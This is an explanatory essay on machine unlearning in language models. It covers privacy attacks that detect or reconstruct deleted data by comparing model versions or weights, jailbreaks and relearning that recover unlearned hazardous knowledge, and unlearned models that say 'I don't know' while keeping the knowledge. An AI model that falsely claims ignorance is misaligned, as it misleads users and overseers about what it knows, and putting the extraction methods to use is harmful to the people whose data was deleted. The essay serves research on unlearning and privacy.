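*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) uses the term "Streisand effect" for unlearning that makes a forgotten example more noticeable. The term refers to the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a website. The lawsuit brought the photograph far more viewers.

In one experiment, an image classifier that recognised ten celebrities had to forget 100 photographs of one of them. The original classifier made no mistakes on those photographs, while a classifier retrained without them got 15.3% wrong, because it had still learned the face from other pictures. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the figure was 19.3%. A classifier that got every forgotten picture wrong would therefore stand out from one never trained on them.

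Golatkar and colleagues measured the *entropy* of each prediction, which is low when a classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The original classifier was very confident about the forgotten pictures, and the retrained one was less so. When the researchers tried to erase the pictures by training on random labels, the entropies bunched around the level of pure guessing, unlike the retrained classifier's. This attempt at forgetting could therefore reveal more about the pictures than the original classifier did.

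This demonstration did not use gradient ascent. Golatkar and colleagues did test a version of that method, but in the experiments with 100 pictures, the classifier still made no errors on them afterwards, so it had hardly forgotten anything. The reasoning still applies to language models. In *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) attribute the Streisand effect to any large discrepancy between the unlearned model and the retrained one, because unusual behaviour can expose the forgotten examples.

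Liu and colleagues also mention that a model can trivially protect privacy by returning constant or purely random output. A model with constant output is useless, but it reveals nothing about any particular example. A collapsed model comes close to this. If it answers every question with "always always always always", the stranger can see that something has gone wrong but can't tell Maren Tolvik from anyone else. But gibberish that appears only on questions about the forget set shows the stranger what was deleted. Developers do better on utility tests when they confine the damage to the forget set, which also makes the deleted content easier to identify.

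### Why a high loss is as visible as a low one

An ordinary membership inference attack looks for text that a model predicts suspiciously well. An observer who knows how well the model predicts similar text it has never seen can express the suspicion as a standard score,

z = (loss on this text − average loss on similar unseen texts) / (standard deviation of those losses).

Suppose unseen sentences about novelists have an average loss of 3.0 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A memorised sentence with a loss of 0.5 has a z-score of −5, which is very unusual. Under a retrained model, the same sentence might have a loss of 3.2 and a z-score of 0.4, which is ordinary. If gradient ascent raises the loss to 20, the z-score is 34. The loss is now unusually high instead of unusually low, and the sentence is even easier to pick out than when the model had memorised it.

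The same holds for the AUC of an attack, because an observer whose rule gives an AUC of 0.1 can reverse the rule and get 0.9. Tiwary and colleagues therefore report the *attacker's advantage*, the distance between the AUC and 0.5 in either direction. PrivLeak penalises excessive forgetting for the same reason.

As z rises from −5 to 34, it passes through zero, and if a developer stopped there, the loss would show no sign of the deletion. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, measured how well an attack worked on a language model after each pass of unlearning. For random data, the attack was weakest after two passes and then quickly grew stronger, while for natural language such as personal details, it kept weakening slowly as unlearning continued. A forget set that mixed the two would therefore have no single good stopping point.

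Tiwary and colleagues also trained unlearned models further to widen the gap. They aimed to lower the log-probability of the forgotten answers by 6 per token compared with the original model, which would make each token about 400 times less likely. This larger change in the probabilities was visible in the models' replies. The advantage of an attacker who saw only the replies rose from 0.10 to 0.30 for gradient ascent, and from 0.11 to 0.26 for another method, CEU.

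### Comparing a model before and after

An observer who saved a model's earlier answers has a much better baseline than the average over similar texts. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an early study of this situation, trained a detector on classifiers' outputs from before and after a record was deleted, to identify whether a given record was the deleted one. On one decision tree, ordinary membership inference had an AUC close to 0.5, about as good as guessing, while comparing the two versions gave an AUC of 0.89.

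Chen, Zhang and colleagues defined the unlearned model as one retrained from scratch without the deleted record, so it met the retrained-model standard by definition. The deletion was still detectable because the model's outputs could be compared with those of the original, and better unlearning could not have prevented that. Publishing only the predicted label, without probabilities, reduced the leak. However, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, reports a later attack that works on labels alone, though it requires a lot of computation.

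Comparing a language model before and after unlearning can also reveal what was deleted. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that differences between the two versions reveal more than ordinary membership inference on the original model. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reports that an attacker who queries both versions can learn whether a text was deleted, and one with access to the weights may be able to reconstruct it. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs deleted text from saved copies of a model, which developers often keep for audits or to reverse changes.

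Anyone who has the original model may be able to ask it about Maren Tolvik directly, so they mainly learn from the comparison that somebody wanted her removed. Someone who could only query the old version, and kept the replies, learns more from it.

### Detecting unlearning in a single model

Most people see only the current version of a model. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked whether an observer could tell from one model's output that it had undergone unlearning. They used RMU and NPO, and their models included the 34-billion-parameter Yi-34B. A simple classifier learned to distinguish original from unlearned models using either their written replies or their *pre-logit activations*, the internal numbers from which a model computes its logits. Users who see only text don't have access to these activations.

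Chen, Pal and colleagues could clearly distinguish the original models from the unlearned ones on WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge. Detection reached over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forget set. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models, and activations gave a stronger signal than text. A detector trained on the activations of one RMU model also worked well on others.

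The result on unrelated prompts concerns only whether a model has undergone unlearning. RMU leaves ordinary conversation nearly intact, so the traces do not depend on gibberish. But an odd statistical pattern in an answer about law does not by itself identify virology as the target. The observer has to ask about virology to learn that. Chen, Pal and colleagues report that output statistics on a question can also indicate whether the question belongs to the forget set.

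Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, studied the harder task of finding a single deleted item. They made Llama 2 7B forget one question and its answer at a time, some about TOFU's invented authors and some about real public figures. They tried four methods, including gradient ascent, and chose GradDiff for the main experiments because it worked best. The observer knew that the model had forgotten something and had to pick the forgotten question out of five without being given the answers. The four wrong candidates could come from any topic, so they served as the unrelated prompts.

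| What the observer uses | Correct first guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 20.0% |
| Written replies, read by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | 19.8% |
| Loss over several sampled answers | 22.7% |
| Change in loss from the original model | 49.3% |
| Weights, treated as a whole | 40.5% |
| Weights, with the unlearning update kept separate | 99.0% |

Replies and losses from the unlearned model alone were almost useless for identifying what was deleted. Deepak and colleagues explain that questions differ in difficulty, so the loss on a forgotten question can rise and still be lower than the loss on a harder one. The observer lacks the expected loss needed to compute a standard score for that question. The original model supplies this baseline, and using it more than doubles the observer's success rate.

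With access to the weights, the observer was right 99% of the time even when all five questions were about the same person, and 98% of the time with 1,000 candidates. In another test, the observer searched 2,878 questions about public figures and found the forgotten one in 27 of 30 models. This accuracy depends on the unlearning method. The researchers stored the changes in a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, and the strongest attack needs to distinguish these from the model's other weights. The attack's confidence also increased when the researchers unlearned for longer or removed more questions.

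None of these models usually wrote gibberish. The researchers had excluded smaller models, such as Phi-1.5, because unlearning often made them collapse or write incoherently. They also checked that Llama 2 still gave plausible replies about the forgotten item.

Neither experiment settles whether an observer can distinguish a forgotten record from one that was never in the data. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that earlier researchers could not do this from an unlearned model's logits alone, but that it is possible with a more carefully designed set of signals. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli use statistics of the logits on a multilingual benchmark that tests whether a model has kept, forgotten or never learned a given fact.

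### Are fluent models harder to detect?

The privacy argument against gibberish assumes that a fluent reply would have revealed less. Deepak and colleagues' result supports this for an observer who only reads the replies. GPT-4's 22.5% accuracy is 2.5 points above chance, and with about a hundred models, luck alone would typically move the figure by four points. They did not run the same test on the incoherent models they had set aside, but a reader could easily pick out one string of repeated words among four ordinary answers.

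Tiwary and colleagues compared eleven unlearning methods on TOFU with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. In their test, an attacker scored how abnormal the replies to forgotten questions looked compared with replies to other questions. The attacker's advantage was 0.37 for GradDiff (an AUC of 0.87), 0.28 for WGA (a weighted form of gradient ascent), 0.23 for RMU and 0.10 for plain gradient ascent (an AUC of 0.60).

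Gradient ascent, the most notorious source of gibberish, was the hardest to detect, probably because it also damages the replies used for comparison. This damage can hide what was deleted, but it leaves a model that no developer would want to use. The results for an eight-billion-parameter model made to forget 10% of the authors fit this explanation. Five methods scored at least 0.90 for retained knowledge and between 0.43 and 0.71 for resistance to the observer, where higher is better. The other six scored at most 0.60 for retained knowledge and between 0.87 and 1.00 for resistance. GradDiff, one of these six, scored 0.016 for retained knowledge and 0.91 for resistance.

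A better test of fluency keeps the unlearned model fixed and changes only the text that users see. Tiwary and colleagues did this with a filter called GapVeil. The original model drafts a reply, and the filter rejects the draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does. The original then writes another draft without the words that caused the rejection. With the filter, the attacker's advantage was between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven unlearning methods. It fell from 0.37 to 0.12 for GradDiff and from 0.23 to 0.11 for RMU. It did not fall for gradient ascent, where it was already 0.10 without the filter.

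This is good evidence that fluent text hides the target from outsiders, but GapVeil hides it by keeping the original model in service, and that model still contains everything the developer had promised to delete. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the weights might be able to extract the deleted data. The filter also suppresses some correct answers. On MUSE's news articles, where the forget and retain sets overlap heavily, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

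Fluent output therefore makes it harder for the largest group of observers, those who can only read what the current model writes, to tell which item the developer removed. A trained detector can still detect that unlearning took place, and fluency offers little protection against someone with the weights or the model's earlier answers. Fluency is also not enough by itself, since a stock refusal is fluent but still conspicuous.

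### Who is harmed if the deletion shows?

Visibly deleting a private person's information can reveal that they wanted it removed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues mention that Google Search received nearly 3.2 million requests over five years to remove web addresses from its results. If a language model responded with gibberish to the name of everyone who made such a request, anyone could check whether a person had asked to be forgotten by entering their name. A hospital's model could expose its former patients in the same way. Gibberish can also spread to people with similar names or histories, who could be harmed even though they had not asked for anything to be deleted.

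Secrecy matters less for a copyrighted book, because a lawsuit or a public complaint may already have named it. If gibberish suggests that the developer trained on the book, that mostly embarrasses the developer, and the author may welcome a visible sign that the book is gone from the model.

Gibberish is poor evidence, however, for an author who wants to verify that their text was deleted. Tiwary and colleagues describe membership inference from outside as a weak and confounded way to verify deletion. They propose that the developer privately compare the original and unlearned models to show that the probabilities changed for the deleted text but not for the rest. On their eight-billion-parameter model, this comparison separated deleted text from the rest almost perfectly for NPO and RMU, with AUCs of about 1.0. Gradient ascent, the method best known for producing gibberish, had an AUC of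 only 0.62, which gave the developer the weakest proof that a particular text had been removed.

Developers usually announce which hazardous subjects they have unlearned. Li and colleagues published both the fields they unlearned and their method, so an attacker who finds that a model writes nonsense about virology learns nothing new. Tiwary and colleagues note that WMDP does not test for this kind of leakage, but the omission does little harm at the level of whole subjects.

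If a model wrote gibberish only about the most dangerous facts in virology, it could show a non-expert which facts specialists worry about. RMU is currently too imprecise for this, since it also removes introductory virology. More precise unlearning would spare that material, but if the output were still gibberish, it would also show more clearly what the developer removed.

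## Does gibberish show that the knowledge is gone?

After unlearning virology from a model, a developer may see it answer a question about a virus with one repeated word. The developer may conclude that the knowledge is gone, on the assumption that a model that still had it would have used it.

That reasoning assumes that a model can always output what it has learned. To complete "Maren Tolvik was born in", a model has to recognise the name, retrieve the birthplace and turn it into the next word. Damage to any of these steps can produce the same "always always always". If unlearning destroyed the birthplace itself, the result is *removal*, and nobody could recover the fact from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If it broke one of the other steps, the result is *suppression*, and the fact is still in the weights but no longer reaches the output. Both results meet the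 suppression standard, and someone who reads only the replies can't tell them apart.

Gibberish does little to settle which of the two has happened. By Bayes' rule,

odds of removal after seeing gibberish = odds before × P(gibberish | removal) / P(gibberish | suppression).

Gibberish is evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge only if removal produces gibberish more often than suppression, which leaves the knowledge in the model but keeps it out of the output. But missing knowledge doesn't cause gibberish. A model retrained without any data on a person's birthplace still makes one up in a full sentence. The gibberish comes from other damage that unlearning does to the model, which can happen whether the knowledge is removed or suppressed. Nobody seems to have measured how often gibberish occurs in each case, but there is no obvious reason for one rate to be much higher than the other.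 Researchers therefore have to look for the knowledge in other ways.

### Reading the activations

Li and colleagues used *linear probes* to examine the activations of models unlearned with RMU. A linear probe is a classifier that takes the activations h at one layer, computes four scores as Wh + b, one for each answer letter, and picks the letter with the highest score. Researchers train W and b but leave the model unchanged. If the probe picks the right letter on new questions, the activations contain the answer, even if the model prints nonsense.

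Li and colleagues trained probes on half of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and they concluded that RMU does not merely mask the information. The result counts against one kind of suppression, in which the model computes the right answer but does not output it.

However, a probe reads activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt, while the facts are stored in the weights. RMU scrambles the activations at an early layer, the seventh of 32 in Zephyr-7B, and changes only three layers, so the weights in the other 29 are unchanged. If some of the later layers hold facts about viruses, they receive a garbled version of every question about viruses and can't retrieve anything. A probe would find no answer there even if every fact were intact. It might also find none in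 the layers before the scrambling, because even the original model may not have worked out the answer by that point.

Li and colleagues concede much of this. Because they change only three layers, they write, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

Their test with adversarial prompts leaves the same doubt. An automated search got the original Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The result matters if attackers can only send prompts. But every prompt passes through the same altered layers, so the test doesn't show what the later layers still contain.

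### Training the model again

Further training changes the weights and can repair a broken step. When Li and colleagues retrained an RMU model on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP score recovered. They consider this outside the threat they were addressing, since a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning just before it offers the model to users.

The recovery is also hard to interpret. The forget set contains the knowledge, so the model may have learned it again. A retrained model would also improve if given the same documents. The recovery would show that the knowledge had survived only if the unlearned model recovered faster or more fully than the retrained one.

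Training on material that lacks the forgotten fact avoids this problem, because a fact that returns must have come from the weights. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on TOFU in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They used gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB to make Llama 2 7B forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, until it stopped giving their full names. They then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. The first asked for other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of other authors and was worded much like the forgotten questions. They counted a recovery only if the model gave a forgotten author's exact full name.

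For all three methods, training on name questions about other people brought back more names than training on questions about the forgotten authors' lives, even though the name questions never mention those authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the authors' lives restored nothing, however long the training lasted, while the name questions restored forgotten names after a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names earliest, and the name questions completely reversed the suppression.

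A model is very unlikely to guess a full name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so the names' return is close to proof that they had stayed in the weights. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the whole answer, including the words "The author's full name is". Training on the same sentence about other people probably repairs the sentence, which brings the name back. Yoon and colleagues found that the unlearned model represents similarly worded questions much as it does the forgotten ones, and that training on either moves the weights in similar directions. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to bring back.

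Other recovery scores are harder to interpret. Yoon and colleagues also repeated an earlier benchmark that uses ROUGE-L to compare a model's replies with the original model's. On Harry Potter questions, training on meaningless filler text raised the score about as much as training on descriptions of the characters. If a model had been writing gibberish, some of that gain could come from its writing ordinary sentences again, because any fluent answer shares words with the original model's answer.

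Fan and colleagues took twelve models that had unlearned hazardous biology and trained them further, either on part of the forget set or on unrelated tasks: math word problems, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both kinds of training weakened the unlearning, as measured by multiple-choice accuracy and by written answers, but training on the forget set weakened it more.

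GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted training on the forget set better than RMU did. Unrelated training could reverse this order, and NPO was then less robust than RMU as measured by multiple-choice accuracy. Math problems contain no virology, so a higher WMDP score after training on them suggests that some knowledge had survived unlearning. By this test, NPO left more knowledge easily recoverable than RMU did.

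Either deeper removal or damage to the models' ability to write could explain why the gradient-ascent family resists relearning. The same three methods also resisted jailbreaks better than RMU. Fan and colleagues suspect that the methods had damaged the models' ability to generate text, which made it harder for them to reveal what they knew. They found that resistance to jailbreaks correlated with resistance to relearning and attribute this to both attacks making direct use of the forget data, but the damage to writing could also contribute to both kinds of resistance. To test relearning, researchers give each model a fixed amount of further training, so a model that has to recover its ability to write about viruses before it can state a fact about one will look more robust at the end.

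This explanation fits written answers best. Fan and colleagues scored the jailbreaks using the four answer letters, which don't require the model to write a sentence. But NPO had also pushed the scores of those letters to nearly the same low value, so the damage may hide knowledge in this test too.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often *quantize* a model, rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits to store. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten text, so any question the model can answer afterwards must draw on information already in the weights. Fan and colleagues quantized models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books in the MUSE benchmark and measured how well each model answered questions.

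| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, forgotten books | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 |
| NPO, material to keep | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
| RMU, forgotten books | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 |
| RMU, material to keep | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |

NPO's score on the forgotten books rose from 2.10 to 30.30 at 4 bits, probably because unlearning had moved many weights only slightly. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, four bits allow 16 values, about 0.13 apart. A change from 0.45 to 0.47 would then disappear, because both round to 0.47. Eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.008 apart, so the two weights would stay distinct, which would explain why the score hardly moved at 8 bits.

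MUSE's retrained model scored about 30 on news articles it had never seen, so a score of 30 does not mean that the model could recite the books again. Part of the rise may come from the model regaining its ability to guess. If so, the original score of 2.10 was not evidence that the model had forgotten the books, since a model that merely lacked them would probably have scored higher.

Rounding the RMU model to 4 bits lowered its score on the forgotten books, but its score on the material to keep also fell by more than half. The model had therefore got worse at answering questions in general. Fan and colleagues warn that heavy compression can create an "illusion" of improved unlearning in this way.

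They did not see a similar recovery on WMDP. NPO stayed at 28% at all three precisions, and RMU stayed at 26% or 27%. They infer that removing a field of knowledge generally survives rounding better than removing particular texts. The scoring may also matter, because the WMDP score comes from the four answer letters and would not register a model that had started to write sensibly about viruses again. NPO had also lowered the model's MMLU score much more than RMU had, which suggests that it changed the weights too much for rounding to undo.

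### When gibberish counts as hallucination

Shah and Le (2025) argue in *The Limits of Obliviate* that gradient ascent comes closer to removing knowledge than a method with more fluent output. They used two methods to unlearn facts about Harry Potter and United States senators from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to give generic text instead of the specific content.

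Shah and Le gave each prompt an *entanglement score*, which is higher when the prompt names people and places close to the subject's central figures. In the original models, higher scores correlated with more factual replies, with coefficients between 0.43 and 0.49. The correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.26 after WHP and became negative, at about −0.2, after GA+KL. Shah and Le infer that WHP overrides the output but leaves the path to the fact intact, while GA+KL disrupts the path and "more closely resembles genuine erasure".

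Disrupting the path to a fact is still suppression, however, if the fact itself survives. The scoring also makes it hard to tell what GA+KL did. Three language models judged what percentage of each reply was factual, non-factual and hallucinated, with the three figures adding up to 100. Shah and Le's definition of hallucination includes "general incoherence", but their instructions to the judges describe it only as "fabricated or false". A reply of "always always always" is neither true nor false, but the judges still had to classify it. Unless they called it factual, it lowered the factual share and so counted as forgetting.

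Shah and Le conclude that, under GA+KL, the prompts most likely to lose their factual answer are also the most likely to get a confident, fabricated one. The percentages can't establish this, because counting repeated tokens as hallucinations would produce the same pattern. If gibberish had been a separate category, the same replies might have shown that gradient ascent damages a model's writing most when a prompt names the characters the model was trained to forget.

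Some of their other results also count against erasure. When they reworded 100 prompts with high entanglement scores to name fewer characters or politicians, the factual share of the GA+KL models' replies rose from 37% to 62%. Vaguer wording should not have brought back erased facts. But the judges saw only the replies, not the correct answers, so part of the rise may be true statements about something else. When prompts about Harry Potter appealed to an authority, the factual share rose by about 16 percentage points in all four GA+KL models. Three of the four then recalled more than the same models unlearned with WHP.

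### Does fluent output prove more?

A fluent wrong answer is slightly better evidence of removal than gibberish. If a model replies that Maren Tolvik was born in Lisbon instead of Bergen, it has recognised the question and can write a sentence, so broken writing does not explain the error. But training can also teach a model to give a new answer while the old one stays in the weights, as in the WHP models. On questions about senators, WHP reduced the factual share of Llama 2 13B's replies only from 55.5% to 50.6%, while GA+KL reduced it to 29.4%.

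Refusals are no more reliable than gibberish as a sign that the knowledge is gone. Three of the methods that Fan and colleagues tested, ELM, DPO and IDK+AP, are meant to make a model decline hazardous questions in readable text, but they differed considerably in how well they stopped jailbreaks from recovering the knowledge. ELM had almost no resistance, while jailbreaks barely weakened IDK+AP, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

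Recovering the knowledge proves that it survived, provided the recovery method did not supply it, but a failed attempt proves only that one method failed. Such failures are more likely when the model writes gibberish. A fairer test would first restore the model's ability to write about the subject, using harmless text that lacks the forgotten facts, and then compare its answers with those of a retrained model given the same text. If both models made the same kinds of mistakes and were equally slow to learn the missing facts, removal would be the better explanation. Researchers can run this test on TOFU. For weapons knowledge, they could use the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* as the comparison.

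## What could the model say instead?

Even if a developer could prove that nothing about Maren Tolvik was left in the weights, the model would still need a reply when asked where she was born. It could guess, as a retrained model would. It could also give a false birthplace that the developer had trained into it, say that it doesn't know, or decline to answer.

A guess and a trained substitute may both read "Maren Tolvik was born in Lisbon." The guess comes from general patterns the model has kept, while the substitute is a new false fact that the model may state as confidently as a true one. "I don't know" is also easy to confuse with "I can't discuss her," but it is a claim about the model's knowledge, and it is false if the birthplace is still in the weights.

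### Hard and soft unlearning

In *MEOW*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use *hard unlearning* for a model that answers forget prompts with a refusal, a blank or nonsense, and *soft unlearning* for one that gives wrong but understandable answers. They prefer soft unlearning because they think hard unlearning would greatly harm users' experience of a general-purpose model. They note that both kinds can do well on tests that measure distance from the original model, but that hard unlearning usually does badly on tests that measure closeness to a retrained model.

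Grouping refusals with gibberish makes sense if the retrained model is the standard, because TOFU's retrained model produces neither. It makes less sense from the user's point of view, because a user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets "always always always" knows only that something is broken.

The MEOW method has an outside language model write several "inverted facts", answers that contradict the true one. It selects some based on how strongly the original model already tends to produce them, then trains the model on them by ordinary gradient descent, without a retain set. The idea is that training on several conflicting answers will make the model less likely to give the original one. In a test of removing 10% of TOFU's authors from Llama 2, forget quality reached 0.63, well above the pass mark of 0.05, and model utility fell from 0.62 to 0.51. A model trained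 to say "I don't know" scored 0.00 on both.

*MEOW* attributes that failure to the refusals, which don't match the retrained model's answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because forget quality depends on the probabilities the model assigns to prepared sentences, not on its replies. Mekala and colleagues' IdkPO model, also trained to say "I don't know", passed the same test and kept most of its utility. The zeros may therefore have more to do with how the researchers trained the failing model than with the refusals themselves.

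### Training towards plausible alternatives

Mekala and colleagues developed Alternate Preference Optimization (AltPO) because NPO trains a model to avoid certain answers without training it on what to say instead. For each forgotten question, they give the original model the true answer and ask it to write a version with different facts. They sample five alternatives, then train the model to prefer them to the true answer.

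Let r_f be the current probability of the forgotten answer divided by its original probability, and r_a the same ratio for an alternative. The loss can be written as

L_AltPO = (2/b) × average of log(1 + (r_f / r_a)^b) + a retain term.

If the alternative's probability never changed, r_a would be 1 and the first part would be the NPO loss. As the alternative becomes more likely, the push against the true answer fades sooner. With b = 0.1 and r_f at e^−20, NPO's push is still 0.24 of its initial strength, while AltPO's is only 0.09 if the alternative has become e^10 times as likely. The loss also falls if both answers become less likely and the true one drops faster, so training doesn't necessarily raise the alternative's probability. In practice the replies stayed fluent, apart from some that slightly changed a name in the question.

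AltPO passed the forget-quality test on all three of TOFU's forget sets. Mekala and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. The figures from these experiments are for the largest forget set. For NPO and AltPO, forget quality matches the paper's main results, but forget utility (the share of replies that a language model judged sensible) is higher than in those results.

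| Training on the forgotten questions | Forget quality | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|
| True answer down (NPO) | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Alternatives up | 2.5 × 10^−12 | 0.95 |
| Both, with plain gradient ascent | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Both, with AltPO | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| AltPO, alternatives from a model that never saw TOFU | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The second row shows that fluent answers can be misleading. The judge accepted 95% of that model's replies, and anyone who read only the replies would have rated it the best model in the table. But its probabilities still revealed the forgotten facts almost as clearly as before unlearning.

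That row also conflicts with the MEOW result, since MEOW trains only on false answers and still passes. Neither paper tests the other's method. One possible reason for the conflict is that GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers that TOFU uses to compute forget quality and also appears to have written MEOW's inverted facts. Training on those inverted facts could make TOFU's wrong answers more probable, which would improve the score without removing more of the truth.

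Mekala and colleagues use several alternatives partly because a model trained on only one might repeat it confidently and spread misinformation. With one alternative, the model gave its own replies a probability of 0.87. This fell to 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten, although forget quality was best with five. The researchers suggest that a developer could then filter out low-confidence replies. But 0.78 is still high confidence in a made-up fact, and a person whose reply is filtered out gets no answer, which brings back hard unlearning.

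### Is a wrong answer worse than none?

Yao and colleagues would reject AltPO's target because they hold that no answer is better than an incorrect one. Their objection is strongest when the incorrect answer sounds right. Their own variant also produced a false statement when it responded to a question about theft with a remark about the solar system, but nobody would mistake that remark for an answer.

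A medical example shows the danger better. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu and colleagues asked an RMU-trained model about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of severe risks to the heart, and the model invented a description. A patient might believe that description, but would probably ask someone else if the model produced gibberish.

Mekala and colleagues accept made-up answers, which their retrained model also gave. That model was more confident in its answers than the AltPO model, giving its replies to questions about the missing authors an average probability of 0.89. Under the retrained-model standard, making up answers is the right behaviour. But developers work hard to prevent the same behaviour, which they call *hallucination*, in ordinary models, and *MEOW* lists a possible increase in hallucination among its limitations.

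Part of this disagreement comes from TOFU. Its retrained model learned about 180 authors from questions that always have an answer, so it wasn't trained to say that it doesn't recognise a name. If a developer had trained a chat model to admit ignorance and then retrained it without Maren Tolvik, it might well say that it had never heard of her. Imitating the retrained model would then also mean answering honestly, so developers would have to choose between imitation and honesty only for models that habitually guess.

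### Honest unlearning

Gu and colleagues, who asked about Vioxx, define an *honest* unlearned model as one that stays useful and honest on retained material and has forgotten what it was meant to forget. When asked about forgotten material, it must also acknowledge that it doesn't know, and keep doing so when the question is reworded or repeated. By this definition, a model is dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact, invents a substitute, or admits ignorance and later takes it back. Neither AltPO's plausible answers nor RMU's incoherent ones meet the definition.

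They tested nine methods on WMDP's biology questions, mainly with Zephyr-7B:

- one that trains refusals, IDK+AP;
- three that scramble internal activations or predictions, namely RMU, its variant BLUR, and ME+GD, which makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible;
- five from the gradient-ascent family, namely GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, and versions of GradDiff and NPO with an addition meant to make unlearning harder to reverse.

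None of the methods met the definition. Performance on retained material was enough to rule out NPO and GradDiff. The original model answered 1,591 questions correctly on a test of world knowledge, while the NPO and GradDiff models answered 53 each. The RMU model answered 1,597 correctly, but its responses to biology questions almost never expressed ignorance.

To measure that, the researchers asked about 1,200 questions and used a program to find phrases such as "I don't know", "I can't answer" or "sorry" in the answers. Whenever a model refused, they asked it to answer yes or no to whether it was really sure it didn't know. The table includes two ways of adding refusals to a model already unlearned with RMU or BLUR. IDK is ordinary training on "I don't know" answers, and ReVa is the researchers' own method.

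| Zephyr-7B | Refused | Refused and kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| RMU, then IDK | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

The follow-up question, "Are you really sure you don't know?", is ambiguous. A model that answers "no" may mean that it isn't sure or that it doesn't know, and the scoring counts both as giving in. Some of the drop from 63.4% to 26.2% could come from this ambiguity. The program also treats "I can't answer" and "I don't know" alike, although only the second can be a lie.

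Training with IDK+AP can produce such a lie. After this training, a second model, with eight billion parameters, refused 15% of the questions but still scored 70.7% on WMDP, compared with 71.1% before unlearning. It had learned to say "I don't know" while keeping nearly all the knowledge that WMDP tests.

### An "I don't know" that depends on its position

In one test, gradient-ascent models gave answers that seemed to indicate ignorance. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" to each multiple-choice question, always as the fifth and last option, E. On the second model, the version trained with NPO selected it 71.0% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the original model.

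They then replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California." A model that chose E because it didn't know the answer should have stopped choosing it.

| Option E reads | "I don't know" | The weather sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| NPO | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| SimNPO | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| GradDiff | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The original model stopped choosing the option when its meaning changed, but NPO and SimNPO kept choosing it. When the researchers shuffled the options so that "I don't know" could appear anywhere from A to E, NPO chose it 19.2% of the time and SimNPO 20.8%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

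A model that always picks the same letter, regardless of the text, would behave like this. It would choose "I don't know" every time that option was at its letter, and one time in five after the options were shuffled. GradDiff's rates of 0.9% before shuffling and 19.7% after also fit, if the letter it picked was not E.

The version of NPO with the addition against reversal gives an even clearer sign. The researchers averaged its results over seven prompt layouts, which differed in details such as line breaks and capital letters. The model chose E 57.14% of the time, with a standard deviation of 49.49 percentage points. A model that always chose E in four layouts and never in the other three would produce exactly these figures. If this model did that, its apparent admissions of ignorance about virology depended entirely on the prompt layout.

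### Steering a model towards refusal

ReVa is a small change to RMU. Where RMU pulls the activations on hazardous text towards a random direction u, ReVa pulls them towards a direction r that the model already uses when it declines to answer:

L_ReVa = average over the forget set of ‖M_new(t) − c·r‖² + a retain term.

To find r, Gu and colleagues gave an RMU-trained model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, and told it to admit uncertainty. They averaged the activations recorded just before each reply began. Training then took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

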